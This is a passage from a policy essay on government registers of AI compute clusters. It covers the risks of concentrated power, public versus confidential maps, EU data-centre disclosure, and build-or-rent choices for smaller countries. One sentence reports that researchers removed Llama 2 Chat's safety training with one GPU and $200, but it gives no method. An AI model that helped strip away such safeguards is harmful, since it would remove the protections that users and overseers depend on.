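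Compute data can also give the state or large companies too much power. A government that knows who uses every cluster knows whom to put pressure on, and if it can also switch chips off remotely, it could silence a critic or ruin a company. Established companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Sastry and colleagues propose guarding against these dangers with legal limits on what regulators may ask, judicial review, independent inspectors and public reports. These safeguards work best if the legislature adopts them before officials collect the data. The legislature could also forbid officials to use the map for anything but its stated purpose, as American law does for confidential statistical surveys.

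However, power stays concentrated if the information is left with industry, since a few cloud companies already control most rented compute and know who uses it. A map could also help competition authorities see how much capacity the largest companies hold. The concern about concentrated power is therefore a stronger argument against remote shut-off and government control of chip supplies than against a register with narrow legal limits.

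A last objection is that focusing on hardware draws effort away from the harms of small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A map of large clusters would not help with cases like these, which Sastry and colleagues say need other policies. A government can still keep a map alongside those policies, because a basic register is cheap and the biologists and security specialists who work on small models are rarely the people who would run it. Ministers' attention is scarcer, though, and the objection would be fair if a government announced a compute map as its whole policy on AI safety.

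### Public, aggregate and confidential maps

A government can publish its map, publish only totals, or keep the whole map confidential. The European Union publishes only totals from its energy database. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces this restriction to an article that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed in early 2024. The European Commission adopted the article almost word for word, so in this case incumbents used their influence over the rules to reduce disclosure.

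Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the rule may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information. A formal complaint followed in September 2026, and Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) explains the reasons for it. The treaty's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible, according to Dnews, a Greek news site.

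Outsiders can't easily check the totals. Jahangir (2026), in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*, reports that a significant share of the operators who should file have not. Dnews reports an official consumption figure of 20.7 terawatt-hours for 2025, up 26 per cent in a year, and notes that the underlying data are incomplete. Without a list of the sites that reported, the public can't tell how much of the increase came from new demand and how much from better reporting.

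National totals are useful for planning electricity or public compute, but officials can't use them to question a company or reach a site. In a small country, the totals may not protect confidentiality either, because if one cluster holds nearly all the accelerators, the national total reveals its size.

A confidential map can include everything officials need, but researchers, journalists and residents can't correct its mistakes, and a single leak would expose information about the whole industry. Outsiders can correct a public map, and it contains nothing secret to leak, but it can't include everything officials need. Outside checks are valuable, as the correction of Britain's emissions figures showed.

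A government does best to publish some fields of the map and restrict others. It could publish each large site's address, operator, power capacity, and energy and water use, which neighbours have good reason to know and attackers can often discover anyway. It could restrict chip counts, network details, backup sites and tenants to named officials and log who views them. Sensitive military sites might need a separate list.

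The EU is moving towards more public information about individual sites. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a proposed rating scheme for data centres with more than 500 kW of IT capacity, with the first public labels expected in 2027. The labels would cover energy, water and waste heat, so they would help residents without revealing which company trains models inside.

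### Countries with little compute of their own

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known AI clusters in operation. A map of domestic compute in such a country would be nearly empty, so its government needs a map of the compute the country depends on. This would record which ministries, hospitals, companies and universities rent compute, from which provider and in which country, and how quickly the provider could end the service. The users have most of this information, so the government can start with public-sector contracts and doesn't need a foreign state's help.

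Better contracts are the quickest option. Customers can ask for reserved capacity, long notice before a service ends, and the right to take their data and model weights elsewhere. The attacks in the Gulf showed the value of keeping copies in a second location. In September 2026 Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, though customers with copies elsewhere could carry on. But a contract can't stop the provider's home government from ordering it to end the service, so a second supplier gives more protection if it answers to a different government.

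Countries can also pool their resources. Sastry and colleagues suggest that states in the Global South could share the cost of a large cluster, perhaps with richer partners. Because this would take years, they propose reserving part of the world's existing capacity for these countries at subsidised prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a coalition of democracies that would speed up investment in each other's infrastructure and agree common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Pooling can be slow even among rich countries. The EU had 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories" by June 2025, but construction had not begun a year later. Partners also have to agree in advance whose work takes priority when demand exceeds capacity.

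A country with land and electricity can bargain over access terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data centre in the United States about $550 million over its lifetime, so a government that can approve projects quickly has something valuable to offer. They suggest asking for clean energy or investment in the grid in return. The government could also ask for computing time for local researchers and a confidential list of chips and tenants.

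Supporters of domestic capacity argue that access to someone else's machines is not enough. A host government can inspect a site and stop work there, which a customer abroad cannot do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues believe that the countries hosting the new data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it, and they want democracies to lead. But they advise against subsidies for such a profitable industry and prefer faster permits and grid connections.

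Hosting a cluster may not give a country control over it, since the operator and the chips are often foreign. The host can shut the cluster down, but it can't make a foreign supplier replace the accelerators when they wear out. Sastry and colleagues add that many poorer countries lack the power, water supply and expertise for large data centres, so just setting aside chips for these countries would often achieve little at first.

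Whether a country should build or rent depends on its needs. A domestic cluster can keep essential services and public research going during a dispute with a supplier, at least until the chips need replacing. At the cost per chip of Google's Omaha site, a cluster of 5,000 H100e would take about $225 million to build. Renting 5,000 H100s continuously would cost $66 million to $131 million a year at the prices used earlier. If researchers kept the machines busy, building would therefore become cheaper than renting after roughly two to three and a half years, not counting electricity and staff. If half the chips stood idle, renting only what researchers needed would be cheaper for up to seven years, and by then the hardware would be badly out of date.
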